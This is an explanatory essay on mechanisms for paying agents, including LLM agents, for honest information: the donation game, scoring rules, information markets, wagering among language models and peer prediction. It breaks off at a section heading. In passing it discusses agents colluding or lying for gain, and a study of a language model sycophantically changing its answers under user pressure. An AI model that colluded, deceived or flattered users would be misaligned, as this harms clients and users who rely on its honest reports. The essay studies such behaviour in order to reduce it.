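# Payment for information as a way to make distributed networks of agents cooperate, compared with centralised AI designs

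## What would it mean for a distributed network of agents to cooperate?

In a distributed network of agents, no single party decides what every member does. An agent is a program, a person or an organisation that observes, decides and acts towards some goal; in an LLM agent, a large language model makes the decisions. Some designers want to build AI as a network of many separately owned agents that pay one another for useful information and keep track of who deserves trust. In a centralised design, by contrast, one model, owner or orchestrator (a component that assigns tasks to other agents and checks or combines their results) directs the work and sets the goals. Part of the appeal of a distributed network comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and no centre can gather it all. However, agents with separate owners may have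 good reasons to withhold what they know or lie about it.

Neighbouring wind farms, for example, often belong to different companies. Each farm bids on the electricity market according to how much power it expects to produce, and pays a penalty if it is badly wrong. *Privacy Preserving Ultra-Short-term Wind Power Prediction Based on Secure Multi Party Computation* (2023) puts the possible loss from poor forecasts at up to 10% of a farm's electricity sales. The farms' outputs tend to move together, so a model using every farm's data would forecast better for all of them. But the companies hesitate to share their output records and weather predictions, because a long record of output reveals how a company runs its turbines and how it fares in the market, and the predictions are expensive to buy.

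Each company therefore holds a private signal, something it has observed and the others have not. It can share the signal, withhold it or report a false one. If every company shared honestly, all of them would forecast better, but none has an obvious reason to go first.

### The donation game

Game theorists study this kind of standoff with the donation game. A player can pay a cost c to give another player a benefit b, where b is larger than c, or can keep what it has and pay nothing. When two players face the choice at the same time, there are four possible outcomes, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* sets out in general form: each player gets b − c if both give, each gets 0 if both keep, and if only one gives, the giver gets −c and the other gets b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are these (A's first, then B's):

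| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B gives, A gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If B keeps, A loses 1 by giving and gets 0 by keeping. A therefore does better by 1 if it keeps, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If they meet only once and care only about their own payoffs, both keep and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had given. This game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a conflict between individual and joint interest.

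In this game, agents cooperate by giving. This fits the broader definition in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), where agents cooperate when they find ways to improve their joint welfare. Each gift adds b − c to the players' total, so the share of the possible joint gain they collect equals the share of occasions on which they give. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that this holds however short the run of play. The same paper shows that the joint gain shrinks to zero as c rises towards b, and that at c = b no strategy within the game can make giving the best reply, however long its memory.

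When a company shares information with a rival, c is mainly the competitive advantage it stands to lose, since sending a file costs almost nothing. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) models this loss for firms that compete on the quality of their predictive models, and proposes a contract that cancels the effect of sharing on market shares. Under that contract, each firm does best by truthfully reporting how much data it has. The result is encouraging but narrow. The firms in the model differ only in how many datapoints they hold, whereas real competitors also hold different kinds of data, and the proof depends on one formula for how customers divide among firms.

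### Mechanisms, equilibria and honesty

Both players keeping is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the players. Here both would prefer that both give, but that is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by keeping instead.

A designer can get a better equilibrium by changing the rules. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into decisions and payments. A simple mechanism for the donation game would make the receiver pay the giver 2 for every gift. The giver then nets 1 (the price of 2 less the cost of 1), and the receiver also nets 1 (the benefit of 3 less the price of 2), so each agent does better by giving than by keeping, whatever the other does. Any price between the cost c and the benefit b would work.

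The case for paying for information rests mainly on this arithmetic, which assumes that somebody knows b and c well enough to set a price between them. Usually only the players know these values, and they have reasons to misstate them.

*Popular information*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' lay account of the 2007 economics prize for the founders of mechanism design, uses the sale of a piano to show how private information can prevent worthwhile trades. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and each knows only their own valuation of it. They agree to name prices simultaneously and, if Peter's is higher, to trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would take place. But Erika gains by asking for a little more than her true value, because she risks losing only sales that would have earned her very little and gets a better price in all the others.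 Peter gains by bidding low for the same reason. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter values the piano at least 1/4 more than Erika does. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile sales fall through, but these are the less valuable ones, so the loss is about 16% of the possible gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade in such a case if both sides are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them from outside.

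A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honesty is each agent's best strategy, at least when the others are honest. The Academy's companion page, *Mechanism design theory*, describes participants for whom it is optimal "to put their cards on the table". The midpoint rule for the piano fails this test. The condition that the others are honest matters because a mechanism can have several equilibria. Honesty may be the best reply to honesty while some less useful pattern of reports is also the best reply to itself. A proof of incentive compatibility in this weaker sense shows that honest reporting can be stable once agents adopt it, but not that they will adopt it.

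### Two meanings of "distributed"

People call a system distributed either because it runs on many computers or because many people or organisations control those computers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, drew this distinction in a 2017 essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. A company that runs ten thousand copies of a program in data centres around the world has a system that is distributed only in the first sense, because the company controls all of it.

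The AI researchers Durfee and Rosenschein drew a similar distinction much earlier. Their 1994 paper, *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, contrasted networks whose agents all work on one designer's problem with networks whose agents each pursue their own payoff. Their example of the first kind is the Contract Net, a protocol for sharing out tasks. An agent announces a task, eligible agents reply with honest estimates of how well they would do it, and the best bidder gets the job. The agents help without payment or regard for their own gain because the designer built them to.

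Such a network can still fail. Durfee and Rosenschein note that an important task may go unclaimed because the agents best suited to it are busy with work that others could have done. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which have drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. On the same simulated road, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, against 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through. When agents share a goal, communication can solve much of the problem, because one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can adjust, with no reason for any of them to lie or disobey.

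When agents have different owners, one owner can gain by deceiving another. A wind company that sends its neighbour a false reading keeps any gain, while the neighbour bears the loss. If one firm owned both wind farms, it would bear the loss itself, so the lie would be pointless, and it could rewrite the program that sent the false reading. Separate owners need rules that reward honesty and effort instead. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" problems, where one principal's wishes take priority, from "horizontal" ones, where several principals' wishes count. Hammond and colleagues argue that more capable agents should get better at coordinating towards a shared goal, but that greater capability may make outcomes worse when goals conflict.

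A single owner escapes the incentive problem only if its agents pursue the goal it gave them. Durfee and Rosenschein could assume this of the hand-written programs of their day, but an owner of AI agents has a common-interest network only to the extent that it has aligned them. An outsider can't tell whether agents share a goal just by watching them, because well-meaning agents that get in each other's way can look just like selfish ones. The outsider also needs to know who built the agents, who can change them and who keeps the proceeds.

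### Cooperation for whose benefit?

Agents can cooperate even while they compete, because rivals can still serve a common goal very well. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a market in which rival forecasters send a client their predictions and wager money on each one. A central operator blends the predictions, giving more weight to those with larger wagers. After the event, the operator pays each seller partly for beating the other sellers and partly for improving the client's forecast. The client ends up with a better forecast than it had, even though every seller would be happy to see its rivals do badly.

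Cartels are the reverse case. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for coordinating their prices over many years. The manufacturers had cooperated in the sense of the donation game. Each gave up sales it could have won by undercutting the others, but gained more from their restraint than it lost through its own. The table leaves out the people who paid for this. Suppose that, with b = 3 and c = 1, outsiders lose 5 whenever both players give. The players still get 2 each and have the same incentives, but the world as a whole is worse off by 1.

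Cartels can collude by sharing information. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for exchanging commercially sensitive information, agreeing not to poach each other's staff and dividing up territories. In a container-shipping case, it made carriers stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, which had let them signal increases to one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recounts both cases and lists the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion among the open problems for networks of AI agents. For example, a channel through which wind farms exchange wind readings helps the whole grid, but the farms could also use it to share their planned bids.

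Collusion is coordination among some agents that benefits them at the expense of others or of the system's purpose. Dafoe and colleagues observe that adding a third player to almost any contest gives two of the three a chance to team up, if only against the third. Calling a network cooperative is not very informative without specifying whether the cooperation benefits the agents themselves, the client who pays them or the public that lives with the results.

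### What a network has to solve

A network that pays agents for information needs a way to price it, get honest reports and keep a record of who behaved well. Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, attempt all three for wind power. In their example, sellers have from midnight to ten in the morning to submit forecasts for the following day, and an operator combines them before the electricity market closes at noon. The client pays a sum fixed in advance, which the operator divides among the sellers once the forecast day is over and the actual wind is known.

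Information is hard to price because the value of a report depends on what the buyer already has. A second copy of a reading adds nothing, but it can still earn money under a careless payment rule. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) tests for this in a market of nine simulated wind farms in South Carolina, where one farm submits copies of its own data as if they were separate contributions. Vitali and Pinson pay for accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that sets a forecaster's payment by comparing the forecast with what happened. This keeps sellers honest and makes the payments add up to what the client put in, but in return for those guarantees, a seller's reward no longer tracks how much its forecast improved the combined one.

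Rewarding honesty is comparatively easy in this market, because the turbines' output shows the right answer within two days. Much of what agents might sell one another can't be checked this way. If one agent reports that a piece of software is well written, or that a third agent did a job properly, there may never be a measurement to compare the report with.

Cooperation also depends heavily on whether agents can learn how others have behaved. In Vitali and Pinson's market, new sellers start with a long-term score of zero and raise it by forecasting well, and part of their pay depends on that score. This relies on one operator to keep the records and on a fixed pool of sellers. A network with neither needs another way for agents to learn about each other's conduct. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game among self-interested agents in which no pair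 meets twice. It proves that if only the giver and the receiver see what the giver did, the only equilibrium is for nobody ever to give, even if the game never ends. The same holds when everyone can see everything but knows which round is the last, because nobody gives in that round, so nobody has a reason to give in the one before, and so on back to the start. Giving can survive if conduct is public, there is no known last round and the agents care enough about the future relative to c/b, but universal refusal remains an equilibrium too.

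## How can a piece of information be given a price?

The price of information, like the price of a gift in the donation game, has to lie between the seller's cost and the buyer's benefit. The benefit is usually harder to work out, because information is seldom useful unless it leads to a better decision. Decision theorists therefore define the value of information as the buyer's expected payoff when it makes the best choice with the information, minus its expected payoff when it makes the best choice without it.

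Suppose a company can launch a project that earns 100 if conditions turn out good and loses 100 if they turn out bad. Both outcomes are equally likely, and declining earns 0, so without more information the company can expect 0 whether or not it launches. An agent offers a forecast, "good" or "bad", that is right 80% of the time. Half the time the forecast is "good", and the company launches and expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The other half of the time it declines and gets 0. The forecast is therefore worth half of 60, or 30, before anyone has seen it.

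A second agent offers an equally accurate forecast, with errors independent of the first agent's, but this adds no value. If the two forecasts agree, the company does what it would have done anyway. If they disagree, they cancel out and the odds return to even, so the company's expected payoff is 0 whether it launches or not. A third forecast helps because it breaks ties. The majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the three forecasts together worth 39.6.

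So the same forecast is worth 30, 0 or 9.6, depending on whether the company already has none, one or two others like it. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call two pieces of information substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each alone is a weak guide to rain, but rain is likely when they are close.

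The value of a forecast also depends on the decision it informs. If a failed launch lost 500 instead of 100, launching after one favourable forecast would have an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20, so one forecast would be worth nothing. Two favourable forecasts would justify launching, and the pair would be worth 22. The same forecasts that were substitutes before would now be complements. Chen and Waggoner found that, broadly, no non-trivial signals are substitutes for every decision. A fixed price list for information would therefore be wrong for many buyers.

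### Dividing the payment among sellers

Suppose the original company, which stands to lose only 100, buys all three forecasts. It could pay each agent its marginal contribution, which is the value of all the forecasts minus their value without that agent's. Each agent would get 39.6 − 30 = 9.6, for a total of 28.8, and the company would keep the remaining 10.8. With only two agents, the same rule would pay them nothing, because either forecast alone is worth 30, as much as both together.

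Paying each agent for what it adds when it arrives would distribute the full 39.6, but the three agents would get 30, 0 and 9.6 for identical work. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, removes the effect of arrival order by averaging an agent's contribution over every possible order. Here each agent is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each gets (30 + 0 + 9.6)/3 = 13.2.

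Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, turned both ideas into mechanisms for paying forecasters. The Shapley version pays out exactly what the combined information earned. An agent does best by reporting honestly if the others are honest and it knows only its own signal, but if it learned the others' signals, it would want to report those too. Under the marginal version, an agent gains nothing by repeating what others have reported, and honesty remains its best strategy even if it knows all their signals.

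Shapley shares also reward copying. If one of two sellers submits its forecast twice under different names, the 30 is split three ways and the copier's income rises from 15 to 20. Marginal payment gives nothing for the duplicate, but it also pays nothing to honest sellers who happen to know the same thing. A client that wants several independent checks on an important fact may therefore find nobody willing to supply them.

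### Why information is hard to sell

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't judge information before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay for it afterwards. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models this disclosure paradox for an inventor looking for an investor. If the inventor explains the idea, the investor can use it without paying, so the inventor explains little or nothing and worthwhile deals fall through. Sellers can offer a title or a summary instead, but then they know much more than buyers do about the quality of the information. Buyers who can't tell good information from bad will pay only what information of average quality is worth, which drives away the sellers whose information is better than that.

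Information is also hard to price because it is often expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so the first buyer can undercut the seller by selling copies. Publishers protect their income with paywalls and subscriptions, but these also keep the material from people who would have paid for it if they had known what it contained.

Information can also leak through prices, even if nobody copies it. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz considered traders who can either pay to research an asset or simply look at its price. If the price reflected everything the researchers knew, anybody could learn it for free, and the researchers would never recover their costs. Nobody would do research, and the price would then reflect no research, which would make research profitable again. They concluded that when information is costly, prices have to stay inaccurate enough for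 researchers to earn back what they spend. A network of agents that publishes everything its members learn faces the same difficulty, since each member would rather read the others' findings than pay for its own.

### Paying after the event

A client can wait until the outcome is known and then pay for a forecast according to a scoring rule, so it doesn't have to judge the forecast in advance. This works only if somebody eventually observes the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the client pays the forecaster b × ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and b is a scale the client chooses (unrelated to the benefit b in the donation game). The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the client adds a fixed fee, which doesn't change the forecaster's incentives.

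Under this rule, forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 expects a score of −0.500b from reporting 0.8. Exaggerating to 0.9 lowers the expected score to −0.545b, because the larger penalty if the event doesn't happen outweighs the extra reward if it does. An overly cautious forecast of 0.5 lowers it to −0.693b.

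A client that paid many forecasters this way would pay repeatedly for the same information. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule deals with this by keeping one public forecast that anyone may change. As Conitzer describes it, whoever changes the forecast later receives the new forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced. A trader who moves it from 0.5 to 0.8 gets b ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470b if the event happens and b ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916b if it doesn't. If the trader believes the probability is 0.8, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.470b − 0.2 × 0.916b = 0.193b. A trader who only repeats the current forecast gets nothing.

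The client's bill is limited because each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the intermediate scores cancel and the client owes only the final score minus the opening one. If the forecast opens at 0.5, the client owes at most b ln 2, or about 0.693b, however many people trade.

The same rule can run as a market in shares that each pay 1 if the event happens. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) gives the formula that links the price to the number of shares sold, where b is the market's liquidity. To move the price from 0.5 to 0.8, a trader buys 1.386b shares for a total of 0.916b. If the event happens, the shares pay 1.386b and the profit is 0.470b, as before. With a larger b, a trader must stake more money to move the price and earns more for being right.

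The company with the launch decision could use this rule to commission a forecast. If an 80%-accurate forecast costs an agent 10 to prepare, the agent needs 0.193b to be at least 10, so the company should set b at about 52. It would then pay 10 on average, and never more than 36, for information worth 30. Because the company pays the agent, the agent's profit doesn't have to come from less informed traders, which is how the rule avoids the problem Grossman and Stiglitz identified.

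However, the rule pays for better probabilities even when the client doesn't need them. A second independent forecast earns its owner 0.126b on average, or about 6.6 at this setting, although it doesn't improve the company's launch decision. No agent would spend 10 to earn 6.6, but an agent that already had the forecast would sell it, and the company would be paying for precision it can't use.

### When traders hold information back

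The scoring argument shows that a trader with one chance to move the forecast should move it to its true belief, but a trader with several chances may prefer to wait. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) analyses a market with a logarithmic rule in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. If their signals are independent given the outcome, as the company's forecasts are, the signals are substitutes and there is an equilibrium in which Alice reveals hers at once. If both signals are 80% accurate, she expects to earn 0.193b by going first but only 0.126b by waiting until Bob has revealed his, because his trade would already have given the market part of what she knows.

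The incentive reverses for complements. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two coins, both of which land heads 60% of the time, and trade in a market that forecasts whether the coins match. Either coin alone is almost useless, but together they determine the answer. The forecast opens at 0.52. If Alice has heads, she believes the coins match with probability 0.6. If she moves the forecast there, Bob can work out what she saw and move it to 0 or 1. On average, she earns 0.019b and he earns 0.673b. If she stays silent, Bob has to trade on his coin alone and the rewards are swapped, so Alice waits.

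Chen and Waggoner prove that this pattern is general. If traders' signals are substitutes in a strong enough sense, then in every equilibrium they hurry to reveal what they know, and if the signals are complements, they delay for as long as they can. With two traders, Alice and Bob, expected profits add up to a fixed sum once both have revealed everything, so Alice gains whatever Bob loses. She therefore speaks early if that leaves him with less to add, and waits if speaking would make his information more valuable. The designer can't always prevent delay by choosing a different scoring rule, because for some signals no rule makes them substitutes.

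Trading can have worse results than delay. If the coins are perfectly fair, each trader thinks the chance of a match is 0.5 whatever it sees. Neither has a reason to trade, so the forecast stays at 0.5 even though their combined information would settle the question. Conitzer also gives a case in which the first trader deliberately moves the price the wrong way, the second draws the wrong conclusion and pushes it to the wrong extreme, and the first then profits by correcting it. This works only if the second trader doesn't suspect the trick. Conitzer's mechanisms avoid both problems by having agents report their information directly and having the operator calculate the probabilities. But the mechanisms require a list of everything an agent might know and an agreed starting probability for every possible state of the world, and few real clients have either.

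### Buyers that can forget

Most information isn't a forecast, so its buyer has to judge it some other way. The blog post *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* argues that Arrow's paradox arises because people can't reliably commit to forgetting. A buyer who took a drug that blocked new memories could read a document, decide whether to buy it, and leave without the information if they declined. A software buyer can do this easily, because its operator can delete what it has read.

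*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), published later that year as *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*, describes a simulated market built on this idea. A buyer agent posts a question and a budget. Seller agents search their documents and reply with whole passages and prices. A language model reads the best offers, buys those it judges worth the price and loses access to the rest. It can then use the purchased passages to ask follow-up questions. The sellers' documents came from 725 research papers. The researchers wrote 110 questions with the help of a language model, each with a "gold" passage known to contain the answer.

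Buyers chose better when they could read passages before buying them. They bought the gold passage and nothing else more often than buyers that saw only titles, by about 18 percentage points for Llama 2, 17 for GPT-4 and 5 for GPT-3.5. Inspection also improved the answers. A Llama 2 buyer's answers kept getting better as it spent more, whereas without inspection they stopped improving after about 50 credits. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

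The buyers also made some odd mistakes. When two passages contained the same information at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both unless it was instructed to act out a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. Llama 2 was less likely to buy the gold passage when it was very cheap, as if a low price were a sign of low quality. The order of the offers affected the choices of all three models. These models are now several generations old, so their particular mistakes are mostly of historical interest. A more important limitation today is that the sellers couldn't change their prices, which came from a formula based on the citation counts of the papers' first authors. The experiment therefore shows that software can choose well among priced offers, but not what prices such a market would settle on.

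The scheme also needs somebody to enforce the forgetting. In the simulated market that is the operator, which controls every buyer agent, so the sellers have to trust a central party. *NDAI Agreements* proposes that the buyer's and seller's agents instead negotiate inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that neither owner can look into. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the hardware releases the invention and the commitment to pay together if the agents agree, and otherwise the buyer learns nothing. In the *NDAI Agreements* model, spending caps and minimum prices preserve most of the benefit when the agents sometimes misjudge a deal. The buyer and seller still have to trust whoever makes and maintains the hardware, though that may be better than trusting a market operator.

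A buyer who reads a document before paying for it still can't tell what the seller has left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of an event with a probability of 0.1. A striking fact raises the probability to 0.4, and a second fact that puts the first in context lowers it to 0.2. Under a logarithmic score, a buyer who sees only the first fact values it at 0.311, while a buyer who sees both facts values the pair at 0.044. The seller therefore earns about seven times as much by withholding the second fact.

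Their remedy is to let the buyer's agent return to the market before deciding and ask for information about the offers, so that a rival can sell it the missing context. The agent must remember what it buys in this process. In their example, a diner learns that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and another seller explains that boiling removes the toxins. If the diner used the fact about boiling only to choose which other facts to buy and then forgot it, the diner would eat the rice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the market will offer can expect to do at least as well under their procedure as under any other in which it decides using only information it has paid for. They have built a working server but haven't published tests of whether rivals offer corrections.

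The paper then considers paying one AI model for each of its successive contributions according to how much it improves the decision, as judged at the end. This scheme fails when a true claim is easy to attack but hard to defend. Nobody will make such a claim, because the first speaker expects an easy rebuttal that would take too much effort to answer.

### Wagers between language models

Where outcomes do become known, agents can show how much they think their information is worth by betting on it. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, use this to combine forecasts from language models with different owners. Their mechanism, WALLA, averages the models' forecasts with their wagers as weights, much like the forecast market described earlier. Each model's payout is

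wager × (own score − benchmark − c × wager),

where the benchmark depends only on the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a constant that works as a tax on large bets. A model can't affect its benchmark, so it does best by making its own expected score as high as possible, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting what it believes. This holds whatever the other models do. The tax makes the best wager proportional to how far the model expects to beat the benchmark. In an older mechanism without the tax, the best wager was either zero or the maximum, so the operator learned very little from it.

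In the experiments, c was 1/2 and the score for a yes-or-no question was 1 minus the square of the error. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to yes while all the others report 0.5. Its expected score is 0.84 against a benchmark of 0.75, so its best wager is the difference, 0.09. A model whose expected score is no higher than the benchmark wagers nothing and drops out of the average.

The benchmark can be the average of the other models' scores or the score of their average forecast, and each choice has a flaw. Suppose two rivals with equal wagers forecast 0.2 and 0.8. Their scores average 0.66 whether or not the event happens, while a model with no information that forecasts 0.5 always scores 0.75. Under the first benchmark, that model can make a small wager and profit without risk. The second benchmark prevents this, because the rivals' average forecast is also 0.5, but it allows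 a model's pay to rise when a rival's forecast improves. Under either benchmark, the operator can also lose money, up to half a point per question at these settings, though this limit doesn't grow with the number of models or the size of their bets.

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four models of seven to nine billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. A small network attached to each model learned from past payouts how much to wager. The main centralised method used for comparison was stacked generalisation, in which a single network reads the internal states of all the models and sets the weights. Separate owners might well refuse to allow this. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, using the first benchmark for WALLA.

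| Test | Equal weights | WALLA | Stacked generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of a medical model, one given the relevant abstract | 71.7 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Four different models, medical exam questions | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| Four different models, general knowledge | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Four different models, one given the relevant abstract | 76.5 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| The same, with another model given an irrelevant abstract | 74.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 |

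WALLA scores clearly higher than equal weighting and 0.3 to 3.2 points lower than the centralised method. Luo and colleagues describe this as matching the centralised methods, which is fair for the first three rows but overstates the results in the last two. When every model first learned to correct its own over- or underconfidence, WALLA's scores in those two rows rose to 86.2 and 87.2. Those are higher than stacked generalisation's, but the published comparison doesn't include the centralised method with the same correction.

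The gap between WALLA and stacked generalisation was much wider on a synthetic forecasting test in which only one copy of a model received private evidence. Error was measured as the divergence of the combined forecast from the true probabilities, multiplied by 100. With four copies, the error was 2.2 for WALLA and 1.3 for stacked generalisation. With twelve, it was 12.6 for WALLA and 1.8 for stacked generalisation, although equal weighting did far worse at 48.7. WALLA gave the informed copy the largest weight every time, so the most likely explanation is that the small wagers of many uninformed copies added up. That would be a serious weakness in a large open network, where most agents have no special knowledge of most questions.

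The experiments leave the incentives largely untested. The models' forecasts were frozen, so none of the models could have tried to gain by lying, and the case for honesty rests on the proof. The proof also shows that a model that wagers optimally can expect at least to break even, but on the general-knowledge questions all four trained models lost money on average, two of them by more than the margin of error. The training method contributed to these losses because it pushes a model only weakly towards a wager of zero, so the model keeps wagering. An owner who was free to leave would have had good reason to withdraw the two models whose losses exceeded the margin of error, and the combined forecast would then have lost their input.

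## How can agents be paid for honest reports that nobody can check?

A client that asks two agents whether a piece of software is well written has no later outcome to score them against, but it can compare their reports. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that pay each agent according to how its report relates to other agents' reports, without needing a known right answer.

The simplest of these rules is output agreement, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) defines as scoring an agent by how often its answers match another agent's. The open network Bittensor pays its evaluators partly for agreement. Suppose 90% of a client's software packages are good, and an agent inspecting a package reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. Two agents inspect each package. Their errors are independent, and both agents know these figures.

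An agent that finds a package bad should still think it is probably good. Out of 100 packages, it will find fault with 8 of the 10 bad ones, but also with 18 of the 90 good ones. An honest peer checking the same package will therefore say "good" with probability (18 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2)/26 = 0.615. If the agent is paid 1 when the two reports match, it expects 0.385 from reporting "bad" and 0.615 from reporting "good", so it lies. If both agents do this, every report is "good" and the client learns nothing. The client also pays more, because these reports always match, while honest ones would match only 68% of the time.

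### Treating a report as a forecast

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed scoring each report as if it were a forecast of the peer's report. As Witkowski and Parkes explain in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, the operator first calculates what an honest agent would expect its peer to report after seeing "good" or "bad". Here, an agent that saw "bad" would give its peer a 0.615 chance of reporting "good", and an agent that saw "good" would give it 0.784. When an agent reports, the operator looks up the matching forecast and scores it against the peer's report.

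With no outcome to check against, the operator turns each agent's report into a forecast of a peer's report and scores it against what the peer says. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent expects the highest score when the operator uses the forecast the agent believes, which happens only if the agent reports its true verdict. With the logarithmic rule, an agent that saw "bad" expects a score of −0.666 from honesty and −0.739 from lying. The operator can add a fixed payment of 1.6 to each score so that no agent ever owes money.

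Scoring an agent's report against another report rewards honesty only if the agent's own observation helps to predict that other report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an AI-assisted economics project that tried to reward honest grading by comparing each grader with a quantity constructed to be independent of what that grader had seen. A grader who always gave the same grade therefore did at least as well as an honest one, and the project's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

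The operator also has to know the common prior, the 90% and 80% figures that the agents are supposed to share. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggested estimating it from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that if agents gave those ratings honestly without any special payment, none is needed, and if they didn't, the ratings are a poor guide to the prior. They instead ask each agent to predict its peer's report twice, before and after inspecting the item. In the example, a prediction that falls from 0.74 to 0.615 shows that the agent found a fault. The agents can then hold different priors and keep them private, but the method works only for two-valued signals, and the operator must collect the first prediction before the agent sees the item.

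A harder problem is that the 2005 rule has other equilibria besides honesty. With the fee of 1.6, honest agents earn about 1.04 on average. Two agents that always say "good" without looking earn 1.36 each, and neither can gain by changing its report alone. This is called an uninformative equilibrium because the reports carry no information about the items. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, cite an online experiment in which people did coordinate on the reports that paid best.

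### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) removes the need for the operator to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share of respondents who gave it ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than the respondents expected. A second score, for the accuracy of the prediction itself, keeps the predictions honest.

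Suppose a large crowd inspects one package. If the package is bad, 80% will say so, but the crowd will have predicted that only about 34% would, so the answer "bad" scores ln(0.80/0.34), or about 0.85. If the package is good, 20% will say "bad" against a predicted 24%, so that answer scores −0.19. An agent that found a fault thinks there is a 31% chance that the package is bad, so it expects to score about 0.13 by answering "bad" and −0.31 by answering "good". It therefore does better by answering honestly, even though it thinks most of the crowd will disagree with it.

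The same idea can identify the correct answer when only a minority gives it. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to get it wrong, so "no" is more common than predicted. This depends on some respondents knowing the answer and anticipating the others' mistake.

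Prelec's proof requires a very large crowd whose members share a prior, though Witkowski and Parkes have a version that works with as few as three agents when there are two possible answers. The rule also does little to reward effort. If its two scores have equal weight, they add up to zero over the whole crowd whatever anyone reports. This stops the crowd from raising its total income by agreeing on a false answer, but it also means the crowd earns no more in total if its members inspect the package.

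Language models offer an unusual way to meet the shared-prior condition, because an operator can sample many answers from one model. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Bayesian Truth Serum scores to train a model that changed its answers to true-or-false questions 23% of the time under pressure from a user. Training reduced this to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The training used no correct answers, but it took much more computing power than methods that train on them.

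A simpler rule called Peer Truth Serum, which gives a larger reward for matching on rare answers and requires no predictions, also reduced sycophancy. Two versions of Witkowski and Parkes's small-crowd rule did not, even though honesty is an equilibrium under both. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers produced the improvement. If they are right, the experiment is good evidence that the scores are a useful training signal, but weaker evidence that the equilibrium theory explains why. The method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so it can't correct a wrong belief.

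### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

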